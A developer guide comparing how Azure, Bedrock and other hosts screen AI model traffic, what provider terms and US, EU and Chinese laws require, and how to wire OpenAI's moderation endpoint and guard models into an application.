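A developer who copied "High" from Bedrock to Azure would go from the strictest setting to the loosest. Even "Medium" can give different results on the two platforms. Azure's default allows Microsoft's example of low-severity hate, "I hate you! You are so stupid." On Bedrock, a classifier could easily classify it as an insult with high confidence, and the insults filter would then block it at any strength except "None".

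A company can also require its own developers to use guardrails. In April 2026, AWS introduced a policy that applies a chosen guardrail to every Bedrock model call across a company's accounts (*Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces general availability of cross-account safeguards*, 2026). If a team adds its own guardrail, Bedrock enforces both.

AWS periodically updates the models behind Guardrails, and the updates apply automatically. A guardrail may therefore start blocking some history questions it used to allow, even if the developer has changed nothing, so AWS recommends continued testing.

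#### Abuse detection

AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, as of November 2026, states that AWS may use automated detection to find violations of its own terms or those of the model's maker. It may block images that appear to show child sexual abuse and report them to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. What else it stores depends on the model:

- For OpenAI's models, AWS keeps traffic that classifiers flag for up to 30 days and analyses it automatically after the fact. Eligible customers can ask for zero data retention. Four models in OpenAI's gpt-oss family are exempt from this rule.
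- For Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, AWS keeps all traffic for up to 30 days, and its staff may review what classifiers flag. Customers eligible for a programme called Enterprise Frontier Safeguards have zero data retention until 31 December 2026.

AWS does not share the retained prompts and responses with the model's maker. The version of AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* online in April 2026 allowed AWS to give makers anonymised classifier metrics. The November version no longer mentions these metrics, so a customer who needs to know whether AWS shares them now would have to ask.

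The April version also described abuse detection as fully automated, with no human review of prompts or responses. That is no longer true for the two Fable models. A company that approved Bedrock based on the earlier text should review that approval before using either model.

The rules for Fable have already changed once. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (June 2026) reported that customers had to let Bedrock send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic, which would keep them for 30 days and could have people review them. With earlier models, this data had never left AWS, which had helped many companies get Bedrock through legal review. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher quoted by InfoQ, argued that without the guarantee that data would stay in AWS, Bedrock was just Anthropic's own service with fewer features. Three days after the launch,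 AWS announced that Anthropic had asked it to withdraw the new models, citing a US export control directive.

By October, AWS had replaced this arrangement for Fable 5 and 5.1, so the June reports are out of date on this point. AWS's *Data retention* describes the setting "aws_review", under which AWS keeps the content and may review it but doesn't pass it to the model's maker. The older setting, "provider_data_share", still exists but no longer sends anything to Anthropic.

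A developer has to choose one of these settings before using Fable 5 or 5.1. Bedrock refuses requests to these models if the account is set to zero data retention. If the developer chooses "aws_review", AWS still retains nothing from models that don't require retention, such as Claude Opus 4.8. The setting applies to one region at a time, so a company that prohibits retention in its European region could still have it enabled elsewhere. The company can, however, write a policy that prevents its staff from choosing anything but zero retention. If the customer allows Bedrock to process requests in other regions, AWS stores the retained content in the region that handled the request.

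#### The maker's own classifiers

Some of a model maker's screening stays in place when a cloud platform hosts the model. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1* describes classifiers that block dual-use content in cybersecurity and the life sciences. They produce the same "refusal" stop reason on Bedrock as on Anthropic's API, and AWS warns that this model refuses requests materially more often than earlier Claude models. HKU SPACE's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra, and Luna are now generally available*, a repost of an AWS announcement, likewise lists real-time misuse classifiers among GPT-5.6's protections. Developers may therefore get refusals on Bedrock without setting up a guardrail, and turning off a guardrail will not remove these refusals.

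A single platform can offer the same model with different screening. In August 2026, Amazon began offering eligible customers Daybreak Blue, a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards calibrated for defensive cybersecurity work. It may answer requests from a security team that the ordinary version would refuse.

### Google Cloud

The adjustable filters for Gemini models on Google's cloud platform score severity as well as probability. Developers who move an application there from the Gemini API are safer setting every category explicitly than assuming that the two services share the same defaults.

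Google Cloud also sells Anthropic's models, and Anthropic's rules affect what the platform stores. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, in effect since 9 June 2026, requires 30 days of data retention for its most capable models on every platform that offers them, with exceptions for some eligible organisations. Anthropic's reason is that some attacks are spread over many requests, such as hundreds of slight variations of a prompt sent in the hope that one gets through. The policy covers Fable 5.2, which is not on AWS's November list.

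Who holds the retained content depends on where the customer buys the model:

- On Anthropic's own API, Anthropic holds it. The same is true of Claude Platform on AWS, a separate service from Bedrock.
- On Bedrock, it stays with AWS.
- On Google Cloud's Agent Platform, it stays in Google Cloud.
- In Microsoft Foundry, Anthropic runs the model and its safety systems flag content for Anthropic to review.

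A company with an AWS account can buy access to the same Claude model in two ways, and only one of them keeps the company's prompts from Anthropic.

### Hosts and resellers

A platform's name doesn't always indicate who screens its content. According to Microsoft, Anthropic operates the Claude models on Microsoft Foundry and processes the customer's data. Customers can choose between Azure's infrastructure and Anthropic's, but Anthropic operates the service either way, according to its *Claude in Microsoft Foundry*. Anthropic also reviews flagged content in both cases, but stores it in a different place if the customer chooses Azure.

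Microsoft applies its default filter to models that Azure sells directly. According to an answer on Microsoft Q&A, Claude is not one of them. Azure's four harm categories may therefore no longer apply when a developer switches a Foundry application from an OpenAI model to Claude. If the application relied on Azure to block insults, the developer may need to add a filter.

Foundry also has a catalogue of models from other makers. For models that customers pay for by the request, without managing servers, Microsoft filters the same four categories by default. The threshold is medium for text models and low for image models, so the filter is stricter for images. Some types of model in the catalogue have no content filtering, so developers need to check the particular model.

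The host matters most for open-weight models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and run. When another company hosts a copy, requests don't go through OpenAI's API, so OpenAI's checks there cannot stop them. The remaining safeguards are the model's training and whatever the host or developer adds. On Bedrock, AWS may apply its general abuse detection to the gpt-oss models, but it exempts them from the 30-day retention of flagged traffic that applies to OpenAI's other models.

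A model maker's rules can still apply where the maker does no screening. AWS's *This content has been blocked by our content filters on Amazon Bedrock* explains that each maker sets its own terms for what customers may do with its models, in addition to AWS's acceptable use policy. Makers can grant exceptions to some of their restrictions but not others. A police analyst who wants to summarise threatening messages should check both sets of rules before starting engineering work. AWS then recommends testing several models on representative material, because refusals vary between makers and between versions of the same model.

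Screening is harder to keep track of when a reseller routes requests to several hosts. If one host filters by default and another does not, the same question could fail and then succeed a minute later, without any change to the model or the application. The developer would also have to comply with both hosts' policies, as well as the reseller's and the model maker's.

Before using a service that chooses among model hosts, a developer should find out which hosts it may use, whether the developer can choose a specific one, and which of the companies store prompts. If the host can vary, the developer can run their own filter on all traffic so that every request gets the same minimum screening, though a stricter host may still block some requests.

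### One prompt on two platforms

Suppose a student asks the homework tutor why the Nazis built death camps in occupied Poland. The tutor uses an OpenAI model, and its developer has kept the platform's default settings.

When a student asks a tutoring app on Azure about the Holocaust camps, the filter rates the question before the model answers. Microsoft's definitions for violence could support different ratings. They class violence-related terms in a historical or educational context as safe, but historical references to genocide and the Holocaust as medium, even without endorsement. The model can answer if the filter rates the question safe or low, but a medium rating returns an HTTP 400 error to the app, and the student gets no explanation.

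If the question passes, the filter also checks the answer. An accurate answer describes mass murder, so it may well get a higher rating than the question. The filter could then block it, perhaps after the student has read two streamed paragraphs.

On Bedrock, the developer has not set up a guardrail, so no optional filter checks the question or the answer. The model will probably answer, unless its training or the maker's own classifiers cause a refusal. AWS's abuse detection may also examine the exchange, and AWS can keep it for up to 30 days if classifiers flag it. This analysis happens afterwards, so the student keeps the answer.

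The developer could make Azure more permissive by setting the violence threshold to "High", which does not require approval. Azure should then allow most questions about the Holocaust, but it would also allow other medium-level content, including requests for instructions on how to hurt someone. The developer would have to rely on the model to refuse those requests. Adding a second filter designed for them would be safer.

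On Bedrock, the developer could add a guardrail with a violence filter. Its strength settings depend on the classifier's confidence, so the developer could not tell from the definitions alone which history questions it would block. They would have to test it on real questions.

### Azure and Bedrock compared

| Service | Always screened | Tool offered | Tool required? | Adjustable by whom | Date of source |
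|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Azure, for text models it sells directly | Four harm categories, unless Microsoft approves an exemption; patterns of abuse | Guardrails, on by default | Yes, unless Microsoft approves turning it off | Any customer, for thresholds; Microsoft, for turning filters off or ending human review | April to June 2026 |
| Bedrock, for OpenAI's models | Possible violations of AWS's or OpenAI's terms, by automated detection | Guardrails, optional and paid | No, unless the customer's own organisation enforces it | Developer, for Guardrails; AWS, for abuse detection and requests for zero data retention | April to November 2026 |
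| Bedrock, for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | Possible violations of AWS's or Anthropic's terms; on Fable 5.1, also dual-use content in cybersecurity and life sciences | Guardrails, optional and paid | No, unless the customer's own organisation enforces it | Developer, for Guardrails; AWS, for abuse detection; Anthropic, for eligibility for zero data retention | April to November 2026 |

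## What contracts and laws require of developers

Much of what providers tell developers about screening is advice. Developers' obligations come from the contract, the policies it incorporates, and statutes. Most of these obligations apply only to particular uses, such as serving children or giving medical advice.

### General duties in the contract

OpenAI's *Business Terms* make the usage policies part of the contract, so a developer who breaks a policy also breaches the contract. The May 2025 version of OpenAI's services agreement makes the customer responsible for all activity under its account, including what end users do through its application. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* also covers people who reach Claude through a cloud platform or an authorised reseller. The current version of that policy took effect on 12 November 2026, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*.

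Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's usage policy requires every developer to run a moderation tool or keep logs. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in effect since 20 November, mention moderation tools only as something the company gives developers. Anthropic's *I'm planning to launch a product using the Claude API* recommends three measures: using Claude as a moderation filter, telling users that they are talking to an AI, and having a professional review sensitive content. The moderation filter is purely advice, but Anthropic's usage policy requires the disclosure in every consumer-facing chatbot, at least at the start of each session or in the interface, and professional review for many high-risk uses.

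Developers who choose not to screen prompts and responses are still responsible for the results. For example, a developer would be responsible if its homework tutoring app exposed minors to graphic violence, which OpenAI prohibits.

A developer that skips optional tools can also lose legal protection. OpenAI agrees to cover API customers against claims that a model's output infringes intellectual property. Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, this cover does not apply if the customer or its end users disabled, ignored or did not use a relevant filtering or safety feature. The moderation endpoint has no copyright category, so a developer that skipped it could argue that it was not relevant, but the wording leaves room for dispute. Microsoft also attaches conditions to its copyright cover. Its *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* generally gives customers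 six months to adopt a newly published measure, so an unchanged application can lose cover it once had.

Microsoft's *Code of Conduct* goes further than the other two companies' policies by requiring technical and operational measures in every application built on its AI services. According to the licensing consultancy SAMexpert, Microsoft's June 2026 terms extended the code to every model deployed through Foundry. A developer who uses Claude through Foundry must therefore follow both Microsoft's code and Anthropic's usage policy, even though Azure's default filter may not cover Claude.

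### Advice and decisions about individuals

Anthropic requires two controls when Claude produces a recommendation about a specific person in any of eleven areas, including law, medicine, credit, housing, employment and education. A qualified person with the authority to change the recommendation must review it before anyone delivers it as advice or acts on it. The affected person must also be told that AI helped produce it. For machinery that could injure someone, Anthropic instead requires a qualified person who can stop the equipment at any time, and safety limits that do not depend on the model.

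General information is exempt from the review requirement. A chatbot may explain how diabetes works without a doctor's review, but not interpret a user's blood test. A homework tutor may explain fractions without review, but if it concludes that a student cheated, a qualified person must review that conclusion before the school acts on it. Some wholly favourable decisions, such as paying an insurance claim in full, do not need prior review, but a decision to pay only part of the claim does.

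Anthropic's *Usage Policy Update* limited an earlier version of these rules to consumer-facing uses and excluded dealings between businesses. The current rules apply to anyone who uses Claude for such a recommendation, so an employer that ranks job applicants with an internal tool has to comply.

OpenAI prohibits automating high-stakes actions in a similar list of areas without human review. It also prohibits offering tools that give tailored advice requiring a licence "without appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". This wording is less specific than Anthropic's rule. A symptom checker that instantly gives users a diagnosis would break Anthropic's rule because nobody reviews the diagnosis first. Under OpenAI's rule, the developer might argue that a doctor who designed and regularly audits the tool is appropriately involved. That argument would be risky because OpenAI also states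 in its service terms that its services are not intended for diagnosis or treatment.

Neither policy specifies what proof of review a developer must keep. If a provider asked for proof, the obvious evidence would be a record of who reviewed each recommendation, when, and what they changed.

### Products for children

Anthropic's guidelines for organisations serving minors list age verification, content filtering, monitoring and educational resources as measures these organisations "should" consider for their product. The only "must" is telling users that they are talking to an AI. However, the usage policy requires products serving minors to comply with the guidelines.

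It is unclear whether a tutor with few violations and no age checks would breach these rules. Anthropic says it will audit organisations periodically. If one has a high violation rate and has not adopted the recommended measures, Anthropic may ask it to adopt them, and may suspend its account if it refuses or the violations continue. The safest course is to treat the guidelines as binding but choose measures that suit the product, since the list is open-ended. Organisations should also state on their website that they comply with child safety and privacy laws.

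OpenAI's requirement that developers take reasonable steps to keep content suitable is flexible, but its rule on young children's data is more definite. Developers must not process personal data of children under 13, or under the local age of digital consent, without first setting up zero data retention. A tutoring app for ten-year-olds could break this rule even with a good content filter.

### Child sexual abuse material

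US federal law (18 U.S.C. § 2258A) requires online service providers to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children once they have actual knowledge of it. The law does not require providers to monitor their users or search for such material, but a provider that chooses to scan for it may have to report what it finds.

The duty applies to providers of "electronic communication" and "remote computing" services. Congress wrote these terms long before chatbots existed, but they could well cover an application that lets users exchange or store messages and images. A provider must preserve the contents of a report for a year. Under amendments from 2024, a first knowing and wilful failure to report can bring a fine of up to $600,000, or $850,000 for services with at least 100 million monthly users, and the maximums are higher for repeated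 failures.

Developers should not assume that the model's maker will find and report abuse material for them. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes comparing images uploaded to the company's own products, which do not include other companies' applications, with databases of known abuse material. Even if a provider scans API traffic, the developer may learn of the material first, for example from a user's complaint.

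### California's companion chatbot laws

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) has applied since 1 January 2026. It defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It exempts bots used only for purposes such as customer service or technical assistance. The duties fall on the "operator", the person who makes the chatbot available to Californians, so they usually fall on an application's developer rather than the company that supplied the model.

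An application can meet the definition of a companion without being marketed as one. *Adam's Law* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) concludes that the definition probably covers some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do. A homework tutor that remembers earlier sessions and comforts a student after a bad day could fall under it, while one that forgets each conversation and discusses only algebra probably would not.

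Operators must have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. They must publish details of the protocol. They must also tell users that the chatbot is not human if a reasonable person could be misled. For users they know to be minors, they must always disclose that the chatbot is not human, remind them to take a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit images.

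From July 2027, operators must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the preceding calendar year, so the first report will cover 2026. An operator that has not counted its referrals this year may have to reconstruct the number from logs, if it kept any.

On 10 September 2026, California's governor signed a second law, known as Adam's Law, which replaces the rules for minors with stricter ones. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text.

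| | SB 243 | Adam's Law |
|---|---|---|
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027, with most new duties from 1 July 2027 |
| Who must comply | Operators of companion chatbots in California | The same, except colleges and employers that offer a chatbot only for education or work; operators that exclude minors have far fewer duties |
| Proof | Published suicide protocol; yearly reports from July 2027 | Documented risk assessment, published child safety policy and independent audits |
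| Penalty | An injured person can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater | Up to $5,000 per affected child for each negligent violation and $15,000 for each intentional one; a harmed child can also sue |

The first audits are due by 1 January 2029, or before the chatbot's first public release if that is later. Operators with less than $500 million in annual revenue are exempt from audits until 2032.

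Adam's Law requires operators to determine each user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Phone and computer operating systems will supply an age signal to apps, but browsers may not. When they don't, Eichen and Leong expect forthcoming state regulations to set the standard. Under the proposed version, a user's own statement about their age, such as ticking a box that reads "I am over 18", would not be enough.

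By default, a child will be able to chat for up to one hour at a time and two hours a day, without push notifications or memory of earlier conversations. Only a parent can change these settings. The memory limit does not cover information needed for user preferences, including educational settings, so a tutor may still be able to remember a student's reading level.

Operators must also take reasonable measures against fourteen kinds of chatbot behaviour towards children. Some, such as encouraging self-harm, match the categories of ordinary moderation tools. Others include excessive flattery, simulated romantic interest and discouraging a child from taking a break. OpenAI's moderation endpoint has no categories for these three, so an operator would need clear instructions to the model, a custom filter, or both.

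For a credible and imminent threat of self-harm, California law lets an operator either notify a parent whose account is linked to the child's or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*, described the parental alert as mandatory. If the operator knows that a child has died or seriously harmed themselves because of conversations with the chatbot, it must notify a parent where practicable and keep the relevant records for at least three years. A developer with zero data retention at OpenAI would still have to store those records itself.

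SB 243's special duties towards minors appear to end on 1 January 2027, six months before most of their replacements under the newer law start. The crisis protocol still applies during this gap, and the providers' own rules on minors do not depend on either law.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act places the main duties to limit misuse of powerful general-purpose models on the companies that make them. The Act presumes that a model has "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Makers of models with systemic risk must run evaluations that include adversarial testing, reduce the risks they find, secure the model and report serious incidents. They must document this work for the European Commission's AI Office. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

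A developer who only calls such a model through an API does not normally take on these duties, but the Act requires providers of chatbots to make sure people know they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious. The same maximum fine applies, though for small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two amounts. This duty was originally due to start in August 2026. The Commission has since proposed changes to parts of the timetable, so the current consolidated text is worth checking.

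The Digital Services Act covers services that carry or store content for their users. These services generally have to publish a yearly report on their moderation, including the error rates of their automated tools, but the Act does not require them to monitor everything. Companies with fewer than 50 employees and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets are generally exempt from the report. Fines under the Act can reach 6% of worldwide turnover.

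It is not always clear which parts of a chat product the Digital Services Act covers. Anthropic's February 2026 report, which covers May to December 2025, treats only some aspects of Claude.ai as within scope. It uses the Commission's standard templates, which Anthropic says do not always suit a service like Claude.ai. A developer whose users can publish or share conversations has more reason to expect the Act to apply than one whose application only answers users privately.

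### China

China requires much more direct control over what a model produces. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to anyone who offers such a service to the public in mainland China, including companies that build on another company's API. A company that discovers illegal content must stop generating and transmitting it, remove it, correct the model and report to the authorities.

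Services that could influence public opinion also need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. The national standard GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025, describes what such an assessment should test. It is formally a recommended standard, but companies have a strong reason to meet it because regulators use its criteria when they review filings. The standard lists 31 risks, from inciting the overthrow of the state to discrimination and copyright infringement, and sets these figures:

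| Item | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Keywords for filtering | At least 10,000 |
| Test questions covering all 31 risks | At least 2,000 |
| Questions the model should refuse | At least 500 |
| Questions the model should answer | At least 500 |
| Acceptable answers in a sample of test questions | At least 90% |
| Refusals among questions it should refuse | At least 95% |
| Refusals among questions it should answer | No more than 5% |

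Assessors sample at least 300 questions that a model should refuse and at least 300 that it should answer. With 300 of each, the model can wrongly answer no more than 15 and wrongly refuse no more than 15. The limit on wrongful refusals prevents a company from passing with a model that refuses everything sensitive, including politics, because the questions it should answer include some about China's political system and history.

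The two refusal rates resemble recall and the false positive rate, but they measure performance on questions prepared in advance. They do not show how often the model will make mistakes with real users, who may phrase the same requests differently.

Companies use their assessment report and filing to prove compliance. For penalties, the Interim Measures refer to China's cybersecurity, data and privacy laws. Where those laws set no penalty, regulators can issue warnings, order corrections and suspend the service.

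### Checklist for a chat product in the US and the EU

1. Save dated copies of the terms of every company involved, including the model's maker and any cloud platform or reseller.
2. Tell users that they are talking to an AI at the start of each session.
3. Identify any advice or decisions about individuals that need human review, and record who reviews them.
4. Decide whether minors may use the product. If they may, set up filtering, monitoring and age checks, and arrange zero data retention before sending young children's personal data to OpenAI.
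5. Check whether the product meets California's definition of a companion chatbot. If it does, publish a suicide protocol, count crisis referrals and prepare for the July 2027 rules.
6. Write a procedure for reporting and preserving suspected child sexual abuse material, and name the person responsible.
7. In the EU, find out whether the Digital Services Act covers any feature that stores or shares users' content. If it does, record moderation decisions and measure error rates for the yearly report.

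## Adding moderation calls to an application

Contracts and laws rarely name a moderation tool, so developers who want to screen prompts and responses have to choose one. They also have to decide where in the application to call it, and what the application should do when the tool flags a message or fails to return a result.

### Choosing a tool

A developer can call a provider's moderation endpoint, run a guard model, or ask a general-purpose language model to judge each message against a written policy. The choice depends mostly on whether the developer's rules match categories that an existing classifier covers.

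OpenAI trained the classifier behind its endpoint on labelled examples and, according to its *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025), did not give it the policy that the labellers applied. Changing the policy therefore means retraining the classifier. gpt-oss-safeguard, a guard model that OpenAI released in October 2025, takes the policy and the text to judge in each request and returns a decision with its reasoning. If a school decides that the homework tutor must not write whole essays, the developer can add that rule to the gpt-oss-safeguard policy the same day, whereas OpenAI's endpoint has no category for it.

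The guard models gpt-oss-safeguard and Mistral's Shieldstral take the developer's own policy. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) groups Meta's Llama Guard with models that come with fixed definitions of unsafe content.

| Tool | Cost | Delay | Control of the policy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation endpoint | Free, with a rate limit | One extra call per check | Thresholds only | Text goes to OpenAI |
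| Llama Guard | The developer's hardware | Depends on the hardware | Built-in definitions | Text can stay on the developer's servers |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | The developer's hardware, often with more computing per message | Longer, because the model reasons before it answers | Complete | Text can stay on the developer's servers |
| General model with a written policy | A price per token | One extra call, longer if the model reasons | Complete | Text goes to the provider under its usual retention terms |

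A general model can be cheap enough to check every message. According to OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026), GPT-6 Luna has cost $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens since its release in September. With a 500-token policy and 100-token messages, a million checks would cost about $60 for input. Answers of 10 tokens each would add $5, and any reasoning before the answers would add more. OpenAI also offers GPT-6 Luna through its Decisions API, generally available since 22 October, which turns text and images into answers of a fixed type. The company describes this API as ten times faster than the Responses API, its interface for generating text. One request can hold up to 400 questions, so an application could ask a separate question for each rule in its policy.

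Running a guard model makes more sense for a developer who has a lot of traffic or cannot send messages to another company. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-safeguard-120b* states that the larger version fits on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre processor. The smaller version, gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, responds faster. Both judge text only. Privacy is a weaker reason to run a guard model if the application already sends the same messages to an OpenAI model, since using the endpoint then gives OpenAI little new information.

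More control over the policy does not guarantee better accuracy. OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard by giving it several policies at once and counting an answer as correct only if every label was right. It did better on this test than gpt-5-thinking, a much larger general model, but marginally worse on ToxicChat, a public benchmark built from users' queries to a chatbot. Those results date from October 2025, so they don't settle how either model compares with GPT-6 Luna. OpenAI also found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard. For hate or graphic violence, where such classifiers exist, checking content against a hand-written policy may be slower and no more accurate.

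A developer could also combine the tools by calling the free endpoint on every message and sending only the uncertain ones to gpt-oss-safeguard. OpenAI similarly pairs fast classifiers with a slower safety reasoner for both biology and self-harm, and the reasoning has used as much as 16% of total computing in some launches. This approach works only for harms that the first classifier can detect. The endpoint will not detect requests for whole essays, so the tutor's essay rule needs a separate check, run either on every message or only on those that a simple keyword filter selects.

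The moderation endpoint is a sensible start for a homework tutor that already runs on an OpenAI model. The developer can add a second tool for the rules the endpoint doesn't cover.

#### Writing the policy

How well a guard model applies a developer's policy depends on how well the policy is written. OpenAI recommends including instructions on how to answer, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and does not violate the policy, and short examples near the boundary. For the tutor, the examples would include a request for a list of parts needed to build an artillery shell, which violates the policy, and a question about what a shell's fuse did, which is acceptable.

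Early testing suggested a policy length of 400 to 600 tokens, but gpt-oss-safeguard can give reasonable answers with policies of about 10,000 tokens. Words such as "generally" and "usually" make mistakes more likely. If two rules can conflict, the policy should state which takes priority, and the developer needs a way to send ambiguous cases to a person. The developer can put several policies in one prompt, though OpenAI found that each added policy lowers accuracy by a small but meaningful amount.

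The policy also has to specify what the model should output. A bare 0 or 1 is fastest. Asking for the rule number and a sentence of explanation makes the model reason more carefully, according to OpenAI, and helps a reviewer see why the model flagged something.

OpenAI's sample spam policy gives each message two labels, one for whether it is spam and one for whether the user is asking for help producing spam. This distinction is also useful for many other kinds of content. For example, a student who pastes in a classmate's threat and asks an AI tutor what to do has sent a threatening text but has not asked the tutor to write one. A classifier with a single label for threats would not distinguish this student from a bully asking for help writing a threat.

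### Choosing where to check

An application can avoid running the model on a harmful prompt by checking the prompt first. It sends the prompt to the moderation endpoint and calls the model only if the prompt passes. A reply on OpenAI's behalf in *New feature* recommends the standalone endpoint for this purpose. Checking first makes the user wait slightly longer for every answer. A developer could avoid the wait by starting both calls at once and discarding the answer if the prompt fails, but the provider would then have processed the harmful prompt.

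Only a check on the answer can catch a harmful response to an innocent question. For example, a student might ask for help planning a week of meals, and the model might recommend a dangerous amount of fasting. An application open to the public, especially one for children, needs to check both prompts and answers.

Either check can go wrong if the classifier receives too little of the conversation. "How much would I need?" is harmless alone but may not be after a question about painkillers. The answer "about forty" is just as hard to judge without the question. Sending the last few messages with the new one makes mistakes less likely, although an old message that has already caused a flag may then cause another.

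Some applications can reduce what they need to check. OpenAI suggests replacing free-text input with a list of validated choices, or answering from material that someone has already reviewed. If students can only pick a chapter and ask for a quiz, the prompt needs little screening, but the generated quiz may still need it.

### OpenAI's endpoint in detail

A call to OpenAI's moderation endpoint specifies the model, "omni-moderation-latest", and the content to check, which according to OpenAI can be one text, several texts, or text with images. OpenAI's *Moderation* defines the thirteen categories below, and the definitions were unchanged in November 2026.

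| Category | What it covers | Images? |
|---|---|---|
| harassment | Harassing language towards any target | No |
| harassment/threatening | Harassment that includes violence or serious harm | No |
| hate | Hate based on traits such as race, religion, gender or disability | No |
| hate/threatening | Such hate with violence or serious harm towards the group | No |
| illicit | Advice or instructions for illicit acts | No |
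| illicit/violent | The same, with references to violence or getting a weapon | No |
| self-harm | Content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm, including eating disorders | Yes |
| self-harm/intent | A speaker's statement that they are harming themselves or intend to | Yes |
| self-harm/instructions | Encouragement or advice on how to do it | Yes |
| sexual | Content meant to arouse, or that promotes sexual services, but not sex education | Yes |
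| sexual/minors | Sexual content that includes someone under 18 | No |
| violence | Depictions of death, violence or injury | Yes |
| violence/graphic | The same in graphic detail | Yes |

Some category boundaries are easy to misjudge from the names. Hatred of chess players counts as harassment because they are not a protected group. The phrase "how to shoplift" fits the illicit category even though it contains no instructions, so the endpoint can flag a question as well as an answer. The self-harm category includes depictions, so it could cover a passage from a novel taught in school.

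Each result has four main fields:

- "flagged" is true if the model classifies the content as potentially harmful.
- "categories" gives a true or false value for each category.
- "category_scores" gives a score between 0 and 1 for each.
- "category_applied_input_types" lists whether each score applies to text, an image, both or neither.

#### One request, from upload to decision

Suppose a student uploads a frame from a war film and asks the tutor which battle it shows. The developer's code first sends the image alone to the endpoint. OpenAI publishes a full result for an image of this kind, and these are some of its values:

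| Category | Flagged? | Score | Input types |
|---|---|---|---|
| violence | Yes | 0.860 | Image |
| violence/graphic | No | 0.377 | Image |
| self-harm | No | 0.001 | Image |
| harassment | No | 0.001 | None |
| sexual/minors | No | 0.0000002 | None |

The overall "flagged" field is true, so an application that blocked everything with that value would reject the student's image. The tutor's code checks the categories, and only violence was flagged. Its policy allows violence in schoolwork unless it is graphic, so it accepts the image. The developer of a tutor for seven-year-olds might set a separate threshold for graphic violence, which would have to be chosen through testing. A threshold of 0.3 would reject the same image.

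The harassment score is low because the endpoint did not check the image for harassment. The documented score for unchecked categories is 0, but OpenAI's own example shows small positive numbers, so code that looks for an exact 0 would miss these categories. An empty list of input types is a better sign that a category was not checked.

The tutor's code still has to check the student's question. It can send the text and image together, and the endpoint will apply its text-only categories to the text. The endpoint won't detect a hateful slogan in the image as hate. If the text passes, the code calls the model with the text and image, checks the answer by the same rules, and records the result.

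### Scores within a generation request

Since 4 June 2026, developers have been able to get moderation scores without a separate call. They add a "moderation" object to a request on the Responses API or the older Chat Completions API and name the moderation model in it.

The Responses API returns one moderation result for the input and one for the output, while Chat Completions returns lists of results because a developer can request several alternative answers at once. As of November 2026, OpenAI matches results to answers by position, so an application that shows the user the second answer has to read the second output result. Code that always reads the first could approve an answer based on the result for a different one.

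The application can use these scores to decide whether to show the model's answer, save it, or pass it to another program, but the scores do not stop the model from answering. They are most convenient in a chain, where one model's output becomes the next model's input and a separate check at each step would add delay.

If the model uses tools, OpenAI moderates the arguments the model sends to them and the results they return, when these appear in the conversation. It does not moderate the tools' names, descriptions or schemas (the specifications of what data a tool accepts). A developer who connects the tutor to another company's tool should read those descriptions, because the model receives them but the moderation scores do not reflect them.

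#### Flagged refusals

The moderation endpoint can flag a refusal just because it mentions what was requested. For example, the sample request in OpenAI's guide asks the model to draft a brief refusal to someone who wants instructions for making a harmful weapon. The "illicit/violent" category includes references to getting a weapon, so the endpoint might flag a good answer.

Blocking a refusal about suicide is much worse than blocking one about weapons, which does little damage because the user just gets a different refusal. If a student asks about suicide methods and the model declines, expresses concern and gives a crisis number, a strict output filter could remove the number. Flagged refusals also distort statistics, because a developer who counted every flagged output as a model failure would include some of the model's best answers.

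To tell refusals from harmful answers, the application can send flagged answers to gpt-oss-safeguard or a general model with a narrower question, such as whether the answer contains instructions someone could follow. When the topic is self-harm, it can add crisis information to whatever it shows, so that users see that information however the classifier judges the model's wording.

### Streaming and audio

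An application that streams an answer starts showing it before the whole answer can be checked. The student may have read everything before the moderation scores arrive, because scores requested with the answer come in the stream's final event, according to a developer in *New feature*.

The safest option is to hold the whole answer until the scores arrive, but this gives up the benefit of streaming. A compromise is to check the answer a paragraph at a time. The application sends the first paragraph to the standalone endpoint and shows it if it passes. When the second is ready, the application sends both, because some paragraphs are harmful only in the context of the one before. This takes several calls per answer, and the endpoint has rate limits. If a later paragraph fails, the application can stop there, but the user has already seen the earlier ones.

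An application for adults at low risk could stream responses normally and remove the text if the final moderation score is too high. Users may have read or copied the text by then, so this is a poor choice for content that could injure someone.

OpenAI's endpoint does not accept audio, so the developer of a voice tutor can transcribe speech and check the transcript. OpenAI released two suitable models in July 2026, GPT-Transcribe for files and GPT-Live-Transcribe for live speech. Its older transcription models, including whisper-1, shut down on 26 February 2027. A transcript loses tone of voice, which can be the only difference between a joke and a threat, and a transcription error can create or hide a violation.

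### When the check fails

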